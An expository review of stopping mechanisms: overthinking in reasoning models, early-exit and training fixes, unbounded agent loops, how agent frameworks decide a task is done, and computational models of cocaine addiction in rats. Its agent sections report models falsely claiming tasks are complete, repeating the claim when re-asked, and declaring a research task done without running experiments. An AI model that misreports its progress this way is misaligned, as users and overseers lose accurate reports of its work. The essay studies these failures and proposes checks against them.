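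Another possible explanation for the pattern is that checking before the answer helps the model find it, and the habit carries over afterwards. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which reflection mostly confirmed the first answer, but training on text that included reflection made first answers more accurate. Some of the excess checking could therefore be a side effect of useful training.

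There is also direct evidence that this reward doesn't always lengthen reasoning. When Wei and colleagues gave three finished reasoning models more GRPO training, the models' reasoning shrank to 91–98% of its original length. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), GRPO shortened a 1.5B model's responses on one benchmark from 4,882 tokens to 3,907, with accuracy almost unchanged. One reason may be that training runs usually cap the length of an attempt and give no reward if it hits the cap before answering, which indirectly penalizes length.

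Some models instead learned how long to reason from examples. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which appear in several of these studies, learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, including any needless checks it contained.

Overthinking can also increase without any change in training. Lotfi and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. With one method at three bits per number, the 1.5B model made 265 errors on MATH-500 instead of 72, and the share of errors in which it had abandoned a correct solution rose from 26% to 52%. The loss of precision had its largest effect where the model was already uncertain what to write next. At those points, the compressed model more often produced words such as "wait" and "but", which begin a new line of reasoning.

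Rewarding only the final answer therefore plausibly contributes to the extra reasoning, but does not fully explain it. A better test is to change how training assigns reward and see whether the model stops sooner.

### Charging for length

The simplest change is to make long attempts less rewarding. One version, from the technical report on Moonshot AI's model Kimi k1.5 (2025), compares each attempt's length $L_i$ with the shortest and longest in its group:

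$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Training adds $\lambda_i$ to the reward for every correct attempt, but adds it to the reward for a wrong attempt only when $\lambda_i$ is negative. Three correct attempts of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens would have +0.5, 0 and −0.5 added to their rewards.

When Wei and colleagues added a length penalty of this kind to GRPO, it cut reasoning tokens by only 2–6% in their three models and lowered accuracy by 1.0–1.6 points. Stronger pressure saves more tokens. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* reports that four earlier training methods for shortening reasoning cut the 1.5B model's responses by 39–48% and lowered its accuracy from 83.2% by 1.2–2.8 points. The paper's own method, SAGE-GRPO, cut responses by 40% and raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

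A model trained this way learns when to stop and needs no outside program to stop it. But the penalty is the same for a token that leads to the answer as for one that follows it, so it can teach the model to stop too soon. These studies do not report how often that happened. The drop in accuracy is only a rough guide to this, because a retrained model may also reason differently.

### Stopping when the answers agree

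Early-exit methods leave the model as it is and let a separate program end its reasoning. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Pause the reasoning at intervals.
2. Insert the end marker and have the model write a short trial answer.
3. Compare the trial answer with earlier ones, or measure the model's confidence in it.
4. If it passes, end the reasoning there and write the full answer. Otherwise, discard the trial and continue.

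A rule imposes the stop, and agreement between answers is a poor criterion by itself. When Min and colleagues applied a rule called Answer Convergence to a 7B model, the rule saved 82% of the tokens, but accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 58.0% to 35.1%. A stop is premature if it gives a wrong answer where full reasoning would have given a right one. Some early stops also turn wrong answers into right ones, so the 23-point fall implies that the rate of premature stopping was at least about 23%.

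Caldarella and colleagues tried a similar rule on models that reason about images. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the average reasoning from 17.2 lines to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The model had a correct answer and lost it on 14.1% of questions, up from 10.1%. Some runs go from right to wrong and back to right, and an early stop can end them while the answer is wrong.

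DEER, which ends reasoning once the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold, kept the 7B model's accuracy at 57.9% and saved 21.5% of the tokens. On another model it used 31% more tokens than full reasoning, because the trial answers took more tokens than stopping early saved.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, first checks whether the reasoning is still producing anything new. A small language model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two neighbouring steps are very similar, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It ends the reasoning when two such answers match and the model's confidence is above 0.98 for the first and has not dropped noticeably by the second. A fallback rule can end long reasoning that keeps repeating itself. Across five models, PUMA reduced token use by 26.2% with no loss of accuracy on average. Without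 the test for repetition, accuracy on the 7B model was 4.1 points lower.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes a more formal approach to premature stopping. Its method tracks the model's uncertainty over its intermediate answers and detects when the pattern changes, using a test with a provable limit on false alarms. A false alarm here is a mistakenly detected change, which is not quite the same as a wrong answer.

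### Reading the answer from inside the model

Trial answers would be unnecessary if a program could read from the model's internal activity whether it had finished. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, could detect whether the model's answer was correct. In terms of sensor, criterion and link, some models therefore have information that could serve as a sensor. An outside program can read this information, but the model may not use it to decide when to stop.

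*TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a module to predict the best point to stop reasoning. In the paper's tests, the module typically stopped before the answer only when the answer came in the last 30% of the reasoning. Answers came that late in 7% of runs. The module had more trouble finding a good stopping point on very hard tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues got much worse results when they retrained this method and another probe, Thought Calibration, for five models. They recorded each model's full reasoning once and applied every stopping method to the same recordings. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on mathematics and science questions.

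| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 60.4 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| No reasoning | 29.7 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 26.9 |
| PUMA | 56.3 | 79.9 | 65.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| Answer Convergence | 57.7 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2 | 45.0 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 28.6 |
| Thought Calibration | 49.3 | 66.1 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 55.3 |

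On two of the models, TERMINATOR did barely better than no reasoning, probably because it stopped almost at once. Thought Calibration left Qwen3.5-4B less accurate than if it had not reasoned. PUMA lost less accuracy, but its drop of 2.5–15 points implies that it stopped too early on at least that share of questions. PUMA's reputation for preserving accuracy does not hold for every model. Statistical Early Exit preserved accuracy best but saved few tokens.

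Even a perfect probe can answer the wrong question. Many probes predict whether the final answer will be correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two runs that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. In one, the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right, so the model should stop. In the other, that chance is 25%, so it should continue. A probe of final correctness gives 50% for both. The decision needs two estimates from the same point, the probability $\pi_t$ that the current answer is right and the probability $\Phi_t$ that the final answer will be. The model should continue only while

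$$\Phi_t - \pi_t - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[K_t] > 0$$

where $K_t$ is the amount of further reasoning and $\lambda$ its price per unit. This is the value of computation again, calculated over the whole of the remaining reasoning instead of one step.

Lotfi and colleagues use an outside program that lowers the probability of 50 words associated with hesitation, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", at every step, rather than choosing an exit point. The model still predicts its own end marker, but the program makes it less likely to start reasoning again. This shortened reasoning by 12–23% on average across five models and mostly preserved accuracy. In the heavily compressed 1.5B model, it reduced the number of abandoned correct solutions by up to 58%. They don't report how often the models stopped too early.

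### Editing the attempts used in training

Wei and colleagues' remedy acts directly on the shared credit that they blame for overthinking. Their method, dynamic rollout editing, makes a shorter version of each attempt during GRPO training and teaches the model to prefer it:

1. The program scans the attempt sentence by sentence for the first point at which it can extract the correct answer.
2. That point may fall in the middle of a calculation, so the program adds the words "Final Answer" there and after each later sentence, until the model completes the same answer and closes its reasoning.
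3. It deletes the original reasoning after that point and has the model write its reply again.
4. It accepts the edit only if the new reply is also correct.
5. An accepted edit scores 1, a correct unedited attempt 0, and a wrong attempt −1.

The edited and original attempts begin with the same text, which includes the reasoning that found the answer. The original's lower score would otherwise discourage that reasoning, so training on the original excludes the shared opening and penalizes only the continuation.

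The three models then used 72–78% of their original reasoning tokens. Average accuracy rose slightly in two of them, from 71.8% to 72.3% and from 63.6% to 63.9%, and fell from 80.8% to 79.8% in the largest. Most of the reduction came from text after the answer, as the credit explanation predicts. The much weaker effect of the length penalty in the same experiments also supports that explanation, although a larger penalty might have cut more tokens.

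Wei and colleagues do not report how often the finished models stop too early. During training, the program accepted edits for 87% of attempts, and 99.4% of the accepted edits still led to a correct reply. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that stopping too early did little net harm on these benchmarks.

Min and colleagues also trained the 7B model to stop without PUMA, using the exit points that PUMA had chosen. With reinforcement learning, the model used 34.9% fewer tokens on three benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.0%. The same training with candidate exits at fixed intervals saved a similar number of tokens, but accuracy reached only 63.2%. This suggests that where the exits are placed matters, though most of the difference comes from about three of the 30 problems on one mathematics test.

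Training a model to stop does not always work. S-GRPO, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to reward early exits, lengthened reasoning by 4–9% in Wei and colleagues' three models.

When training succeeds, the model learns a stop signal in the sense that it produces the end marker sooner without outside help. The signal partly transfers to other kinds of work. Wei and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, which shortened their reasoning by 22–32% on the AIME tests but by 8–17% on programming problems. The training also depends on answers that a program can verify, because it cannot identify where the necessary reasoning ends without them.

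## Agent loops with no effective limit

A model that overthinks still ends its reply, because the program running it limits the reply's length. An agent can go on for much longer, since each reply may request a tool, which leads to another reply. Hou and colleagues use the term "infinite agentic loop" for a cycle that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective condition to end it. Some are ordinary loops in the code, while others arise when a program retries after an error or when agents keep passing work to one another. A run may still end after three rounds if the model happens to stop, but nothing guarantees this.

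### A search that can repeat forever

Their main example comes from the code that a project called bisheng uses to run Moonshot AI's models:

1. The program sends the model the conversation so far.
2. The model replies, and a field in the reply gives the reason it ended. One possible reason is that the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
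4. If the reason was a tool request, the program goes back to step 1. Otherwise it returns the reply.

No limit on searches, rounds or time applies to this cycle. Each search lengthens the conversation, and the model has to process all of it again in the next round. If a conversation starts at 2,000 tokens and each search adds 1,000, the model processes 65,000 tokens of input over 10 rounds and 5.15 million over 100, about 79 times as many.

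The "break" command in the code ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one reply. If the model calls only some other tool, the program adds nothing to the conversation and sends the same text again.

The whole cycle runs inside the component that calls the model, so a step limit elsewhere in the agent might count a hundred searches as one step.

### What a scan of the code can find

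Hou and colleagues wrote a program to look for other cases by analysing an agent's code without running it. The program traces the possible cycles, keeps those that could repeat resource-intensive work or lengthen the agent's history, and checks whether a limit covers each one. The model's decision to stop does not count as a limit.

The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects built with eight agent frameworks and found 340 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 74, and two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. That is only 0.7% of the projects, but the scan missed some cases. The researchers confirmed seven more by checking places that two other methods had flagged. The language model's filtering also varied somewhat, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two repeat runs.

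The most common problem, with 17 cases, was retrying without limit. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the plan or rejects it. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by telling the model to "Respond with a real output" and trying again. Both programs correctly detect that they have no usable result, but neither has a rule for when to give up.

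A confirmed case is one where the code allows endless repetition, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. Hou and colleagues cite blog posts and community reports of such failures in deployed agents, but they do not measure how often the failures occur.

The scan also cannot detect whether an agent is making progress, so an agent that wastes most of its steps passes if it has a limit.

### Setting the limit

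Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets covering the whole cycle, so that developers do not have to remember to add them. Developers should also cap retries, running time and the length of the history, rather than rely on the model to stop calling tools.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also requires limits on autonomous work. The assistant and the user must share a clear understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. Every agreement must include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new agreement. If the assistant delegates work, it must make sure the other agents keep to the same terms and obey any request to stop.

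In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Each action within the agreed limits should be proportionate to the goal. OpenAI counts even generating text as a possible side effect, because it can use the user's time and money, so a model has reason to avoid needless checks.

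OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list these rules among the main changes.

### Who decides that the work is done

A well-designed agent should rarely reach its hard limit, so it also needs an ordinary way to finish. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue after each turn. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model produces:

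- a reply with no tool request, as in the basic agent loop
- a set phrase, such as "CAMEL_TASK_DONE" in the framework CAMEL
- a call to a special tool for finishing

Three frameworks leave the decision to rules in the surrounding program. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, gives a step limit but does not explain how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general. Several of the 13 also have a step limit as a backstop. But most depend on a single signal from the model to recognise a finished task, whereas a mouse has several partly redundant signals that help to end a meal.

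An agent can easily send the first kind of signal by accident. If any reply without a tool request ends the run, a progress update or a question ends it just as a finished answer does. OpenHands, the framework in which Cim and colleagues measured most of their termination lags, marks a run as "finished" after any such reply, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

### Reporting progress

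If a model's output determines when work stops, the model needs to judge its progress correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with telephone and internet problems. They told the agent to end every message with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system and checking its state.

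Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks usually left the tag out. The table shows the percentage of cases in which four generations of OpenAI models gave the right tag. For the two newest, the figures count a tag as right even if it had extra formatting that broke the rules. The first column combines the first two stages because the system's state is not enough to distinguish them.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Complete |
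|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

When the older models were wrong partway through a task, they usually named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes partway through but often failed to report that a task was complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern and were correct about 64% of the time at completion.

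Astra's errors followed a pattern. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where it had handed the customer to a human, or in 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. It was right in 65 of the remaining 75. Astra may have a stricter criterion for completion than the benchmark, and many people would agree that a repair isn't finished until the customer says it works. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by searching for keywords, so the grouping is approximate. The tags did not control when the conversation ended, so this result does not show that Astra worked longer than it needed to.

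Models can also become more likely to report that a task is complete when the task itself has not changed. In another experiment, researchers gave nine models scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. After the first step, the models wrongly reported in 6.2% of responses that the task was complete. When the researchers removed the tool for the second step and stated that another system would handle that step, the rate rose to 64.4%, although the step had still not been done.

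In some models' output, "complete" may have meant that nothing remained for the model to do, which would have been true. But a program that treats "complete" as a sign that the user's request has been met would still stop too early.

Asking the model again is a weak safeguard. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues took cases where six models had wrongly reported completion and asked each model to state the stage again. All 820 replies repeated the mistake.

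### Stopping too soon

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines formal tests for overrun and premature stopping that apply to the record of a run. A program can detect work after the final answer from the order of events, but it needs a specification of what the task required to detect a premature stop.

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to raise a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5 when the agent declared itself done, and the program ended the run. The run used a version of the benchmark with no simulated customer, where the agent's own signal ends the task. In that version, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30, although some of those failures may have had other causes.

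An agent can also mistake the end of one stage for the end of the job. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had proposed a hypothesis and a way to test it. The model then announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction", but it had not written or run any experiment.

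*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied ten models acting as embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success came when they had made no measurable progress, meaning they had not moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object. Their correct reports came on average only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after they had reached the goal. If premature stops came from a slightly low standard for stopping, most false reports should have come when the task was nearly finished. Many of them therefore look more like a failure to register the state of the world than the result of a low standard.

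The rule that ends the run also matters. Wang and colleagues had eight models attempt 12 two-step tasks six times each under different rules. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome and leaves out a few that ended for technical reasons.

| What controls the run | Task completed | Ended by a missing tag | Ended by a false report | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stage tag | 40.8 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 33.3 |
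| Absence of a tool request | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Program checks the task | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Program checks the task and permits default values | 81.1 | 0 | 0 | 18.6 |

A run stalled when the model returned control to a user who had nothing to add. Under the tag rule, far more runs ended because the model left out the tag than because it wrongly reported that it was finished. So a stopping rule can cut off work that the model hasn't reported as finished.

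In the last two arrangements, the program read the state of the task itself and told the model to continue if any step remained. In the more successful of the two, the message also told the model to use default values for any missing details. The user's messages in the first two arrangements gave the same permission, so the last row is the fairer comparison with them. Without that permission, the program's check did no better than the tag. Correctly telling an agent that work remains is of little use if the agent is waiting for information nobody will provide. Wang and colleagues caution that the arrangements differed in other ways too, so moving the decision out of the model may not account for the whole gain.

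### Making the agent show its evidence

For tasks with definite answers, a program can check the grounds for stopping in more detail. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent may finish only if a separate checker accepts its evidence. Suppose that the task is to report the combined sales of two shops in March:

1. The checker starts with a trusted contract, which the agent cannot write. It lists the answers required, the shops and dates they must cover, and the calculations allowed.
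2. During the run, the system keeps a receipt for each tool call, with its source, its result and whether it succeeded.
3. When the agent wants to finish, it submits a certificate. For each answer, this gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation used.
4. The checker confirms that the certificate matches the task and the stored receipts, and that no required answer is missing.
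5. It confirms that each receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right shop and month.
6. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's answer.
7. If every check passes, the run ends. Otherwise the checker tells the agent to continue and gives the reason.

The agent would fail at step 5 if it had looked up February's sales for one shop, and at step 6 if it had added the figures wrongly. The checker follows fixed rules and does not use a language model, so a confident tone cannot affect the result.

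Liu first tested the method on 36 artificial tasks, each with eight kinds of fault. The checker accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, while an existing program for judging completion accepted 252. This test favoured the new method because the faults closely matched the rules it enforces.

In a second test, agents acted on the checker's decisions. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, no agent using the checker stopped without support for its answer, compared with 40 using a controller based on the existing program. A language model that read the full record allowed 18 unsupported stops, and it also wrongly prevented agents from stopping in 21 of 66 runs where the evidence was already complete.

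The stricter rule did not reduce proper completions. Agents properly completed 97 of 132 tasks with the checker and 92 with the controller. But the checker let agents stop in all 66 runs that began with complete evidence, which implies that only about 31 of the other 66 reached a supported answer. Agents had at most four decisions and three extra tool calls, and many ran out. The checker prevented false endings more reliably than it helped agents finish. It also added almost one decision and about a quarter of a cent to the average run.

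Liu stresses that the certificate proves only that the recorded evidence supports the answer. The evidence may be false, and the contract may leave out something important. Someone must also specify in advance what a complete answer contains, which is hard for a request such as improving a codebase. Because the checker can keep rejecting answers, the loop still needs a hard limit.

### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

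Semantic early stopping requires no list of conditions. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, applied it to a pair of agents, one of which writes an answer while the other criticises it. Developers usually let such a pair run for a fixed number of rounds. Here, the program turns each draft into a list of numbers, $e_t$, that represents its meaning, as PUMA does with steps of reasoning. It then calculates the distance between each draft and the one before:

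$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

Two drafts with the same meaning should have a distance close to 0. The loop ends when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six rounds. Unlike PUMA, this rule does not also check whether the answers agree.

When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the second draft was a distance of 0.144 from the first, the third was 0.027 from the second, and the fourth was only 0.007 from the third, so the loop ended there. The fourth draft had 162 words, compared with 110 in the third, but the extra words hardly changed the meaning.

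On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds. The average quality score was almost the same (0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1), though the scores varied too much to rule out a small loss. Shrivastava also tried a fuller version, in which a language model graded every draft and the loop could end when the grade stopped rising. It used 129% more tokens than six full rounds, because the grading used more tokens than stopping early saved.

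The best practical rule was to return the first draft. This used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and had the highest average score of any practical rule, 0.700 against 0.670 for the sixth draft, although that difference could be due to chance. The questions had short answers that a single draft could often supply, so revision could add little. It might help more with longer pieces.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average to 0.785, though some of that gain is luck. Shrivastava concludes that saving tokens by stopping early is easier than finding the best draft.

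The rule detects that an answer has stopped changing, not that it is good enough, so a wrong answer that the writer keeps repeating ends the loop just as a right one does. The rule also suits only loops that keep revising the same text. A coding agent may leave its patch unchanged for ten steps while it reads the file that will reveal its mistake.

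## Drug use that does not satisfy

A rat that can inject itself with cocaine for an hour a day pauses after almost every dose, which suggests that drug use can have a stop signal. Addiction looks as if it has none, because a person may keep taking a drug after it has ruined their health or lost them their job.

### Rats that hold a level

In the usual experiment, a rat presses a lever and a pump delivers a small dose of cocaine into a vein. At the start of a session, the rat takes several doses close together. Then it presses at a steady rate, waiting longer between presses if each dose is larger.

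In 1999 Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman explained this rhythm with a "satiety threshold". In their model, the rat presses only when the amount of cocaine in its body falls to the threshold $L$. If the body clears cocaine at rate $k$, a dose $D$ taken at the threshold keeps the rat above it for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1 + \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is 2 mg per kilogram of body weight and half the cocaine disappears every ten minutes (both numbers are invented). A dose of 0.5 mg/kg then lasts 3.2 minutes and one of 1 mg/kg lasts 5.8 minutes, so the rat with the larger dose presses less often.

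A rat like this has a working sensor, criterion and link. The signal acts like satiety because it delays the next dose. Norman and Tsibulsky later added a second, lower threshold, below which rats stop pressing altogether. Hunger is strongest when the body lacks food, but a trained rat with no cocaine in its body may need a first dose from the experimenter before it starts pressing.

### Six hours a day

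In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob showed that this regulation can change. They gave one group of rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and another group for six. Over the following weeks, intake stayed stable in the one-hour group but rose in the six-hour group. The six-hour rats came to take more even in the first hour of a session, when both groups had the same access.

Ahmed and Koob thought that the rats were still regulating their intake, but around a higher level. According to *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, they suggested that the set point of the reward system deteriorates gradually. A rat that did not regulate its intake at all would presumably press as fast as it could from the first day.

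Escalation may also come with reduced learning from unrewarded choices. *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning* tested rats on a task in which the rewarded choice changed from time to time. The rats that had escalated their cocaine intake most were less likely than others to switch after an unrewarded choice, but they responded normally to rewarded ones. The deficit was present eight days after their last cocaine, so intoxication does not explain it. An animal with this deficit will be slow to give up anything that has stopped being rewarding, whatever its set point.

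### A learning signal that never settles

*Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) proposes a mechanism without a set point. It starts from the theory that brief bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carry the difference between actual and expected reward, known in reinforcement learning as the prediction error. Once an animal predicts a food reward correctly, the error is zero, so the burst at the moment of reward disappears and learning stops.

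Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish modelled this as a surge $D$ that no prediction can cancel. Let $V(s)$ be the learned value of a situation $s$, meaning the total future reward the animal expects from it. When the animal moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $R$, the error is

$$\delta = \max\Big\{\gamma^{\tau}\big[R(s') + V(s')\big] - V(s) + D(s'),\; D(s')\Big\}$$

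and the value changes by a fraction $\eta$ of that error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma^{\tau}$ discounts the reward to account for the delay $\tau$. The second term inside the braces keeps the error from falling below $D$.

The table shows how the value of a lever changes over five rewards. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation leaves out the delay and sets the value of anything after the reward to zero. Food and drug both have a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the drug adds a surge of 0.2.

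| Reward number | Error, food | Value, food | Error, drug | Value, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

The value of the food lever approaches 1 and stays there. At the fourth dose of the drug, the first term would give an error of 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15, so the floor of 0.2 applies instead. From that dose on, each dose adds 0.1 to the drug's value, which reaches 10.75 by the hundredth.

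The floor matters more than the surge because, without the floor, the error would reach zero when the value was 1.2, and the animal would overrate the drug by only 20%. The endless growth depends on the assumption that a dose can never disappoint an animal, however much it expected.

In Redish's simulations, the surge was only a fortieth the size of the ordinary reward, but the more often the simulated animals took the drug, the more likely they became to choose it. They also became harder to deter. When each choice carried a penalty, drug choices fell about half as steeply as choices of a natural reward.

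Redish thought the body's own adjustments would keep value from growing without limit in a brain, and he showed that the simulation behaved similarly if dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. The model also left out the way animals adjust their intake to the amount of drug in their bodies. It can therefore explain why a rat comes to prefer the cocaine lever, but not why the rat then waits three minutes before pressing again. It also does not easily explain gambling, where no drug causes the dopamine surge.

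### The blocking test

Other researchers could test the model using an effect that psychologists call blocking. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and the food then comes with the tone and a light together, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In the model, cocaine should always produce an error, so Redish predicted that with cocaine in place of food, animals would learn about the light too.

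In a 2007 experiment by Leigh Panlilio and colleagues, some rats first learned to associate one stimulus with cocaine, then received cocaine with that stimulus and a new one together. These rats learned less about the new stimulus than rats without the earlier training, an effect called blocking that also occurs with food.

The result is stronger evidence against a large surge than against a small one. With the numbers in Redish's simulation, a rat without earlier training would start with an error of about 1.025, and a trained rat would have an error of 0.025. The trained rat would still learn about the new stimulus, but so slowly that a short experiment might miss it.

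The evidence better supports another of the model's predictions, that after training dopamine rises twice, once at the signal for cocaine and again at the cocaine itself. Redish cites measurements in rats that found both rises. A surge can therefore persist after the animal has learned to expect the drug, though the blocking result casts doubt on whether the animal still learns from it. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as a way decision-making can go wrong, with the uncancelled surge as one of several possible faults.

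### A brake set to the wrong level

*Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Gutkin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) instead builds its model around a set point, using the earlier idea that reward is a reduction of drive. In the model, cocaine raises an internal quantity that the brain tries to hold at the set point. A dose is rewarding only while that quantity is too low, which produces the regular pauses between doses.

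Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and the set point falls back slowly when the animal is without the drug. If the animal has access for one hour a day, the set point recovers in the other 23 hours. With six hours of access, there isn't enough time for a full recovery, so each session starts from a higher set point than the last, and intake escalates.

The invented satiety threshold example shows how large the effect could be. If the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 mg/kg, a 0.5 mg/kg dose lasts 1.7 minutes instead of 3.2, so the rat takes about 35 doses an hour instead of 19. It still stops after each dose. Of the three parts, the sensor and the link work, but the criterion has moved.

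*From concepts to treatment* describes an older explanation, the opponent-process theory, in which people first take a drug because it feels good and later take it to relieve a persistent bad mood that the drug has helped to create. The level they are trying to reach may not have changed, but they start further below it. A record of doses cannot show whether the target has risen or the starting point has fallen, because people would take more of the drug in either case. The two would feel different to the person and might need different treatments.

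Both kinds of model explain escalation better than Redish's does, since they also explain the pauses. They explain less well why drug use can become insensitive to consequences. An animal whose set point for water has risen will drink more, but it may still avoid a water bottle that shocks it.

### Use despite punishment

Some rats keep taking cocaine even when doses come with electric shocks. Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza reported in 2004 on rats that had taken cocaine for about three months. They scored each rat on three tests: whether it kept seeking the drug when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it kept taking the drug when doses came with a foot shock. About 17% of the rats scored high on all three.

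In a 2007 experiment by Yann Pelloux, Barry Everitt and Anthony Dickinson, rats had to press a lever to get access to cocaine, and some of these presses brought a shock instead. Rats with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking the drug, but about a fifth of those with a long history continued.

Both findings fit the part of Redish's model in which longer use makes an animal harder to deter. But the model also implies that every animal with enough experience of the drug should become hard to deter, and about four in five did not. Cocaine's effect on dopamine occurs in all of them, so something else must distinguish the minority.

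The minority's persistence is also hard to interpret. A rat may keep pressing because it wants cocaine enough to accept the shock, because it cannot hold back an action it has begun, or because it never properly learns that its own pressing causes the shock. Only the second explanation resembles a failure to stop despite judging that one should. The third is plausible for some animals, given the rats that were slow to change course after unrewarded choices.

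### Poor alternatives

Some researchers doubt that addiction is a failure to stop. In his 2009 book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman cites large surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had quit by about age 30, usually without treatment. Many gave ordinary reasons, such as money or family. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people with addictions keep using drugs partly because the drugs help them, for example by relieving misery, and that those with little else in their lives have less reason to stop. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* criticizes models like Redish's for describing addiction as a pathological compulsion, which may not match what people with addictions experience.

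The marginal value theorem makes this view precise, because under it the best time to leave a patch depends on what the rest of the environment offers. In most cocaine experiments, the rest of the environment is an empty cage, so even an animal with a good stopping rule would stay at the lever for a very long time.

Magalie Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in 2007 by adding a second lever that gave a drink sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. When rats could choose only one lever at a time, 94% preferred the drink to cocaine. In a larger analysis in 2010, Ahmed's group found that most rats gave up cocaine for the sweet drink however much cocaine they had taken before, and fewer than 15% of the heaviest users kept choosing cocaine.

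Social contact can also compete with cocaine. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place reversed the preference, and four more cocaine sessions reversed it again. The experiment measured where mice chose to spend time, so it is only indirect evidence about drug taking.

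People respond to alternatives too. Redish cites studies in which people offered cocaine or money chose cocaine less often as the amount of money rose, and he suggests that this is why treatment programmes that pay patients in vouchers have some success. His model allows for this, but also predicts that alternatives become less attractive as drug use continues. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the finding that most rats with heavy exposure still chose the sweet drink.

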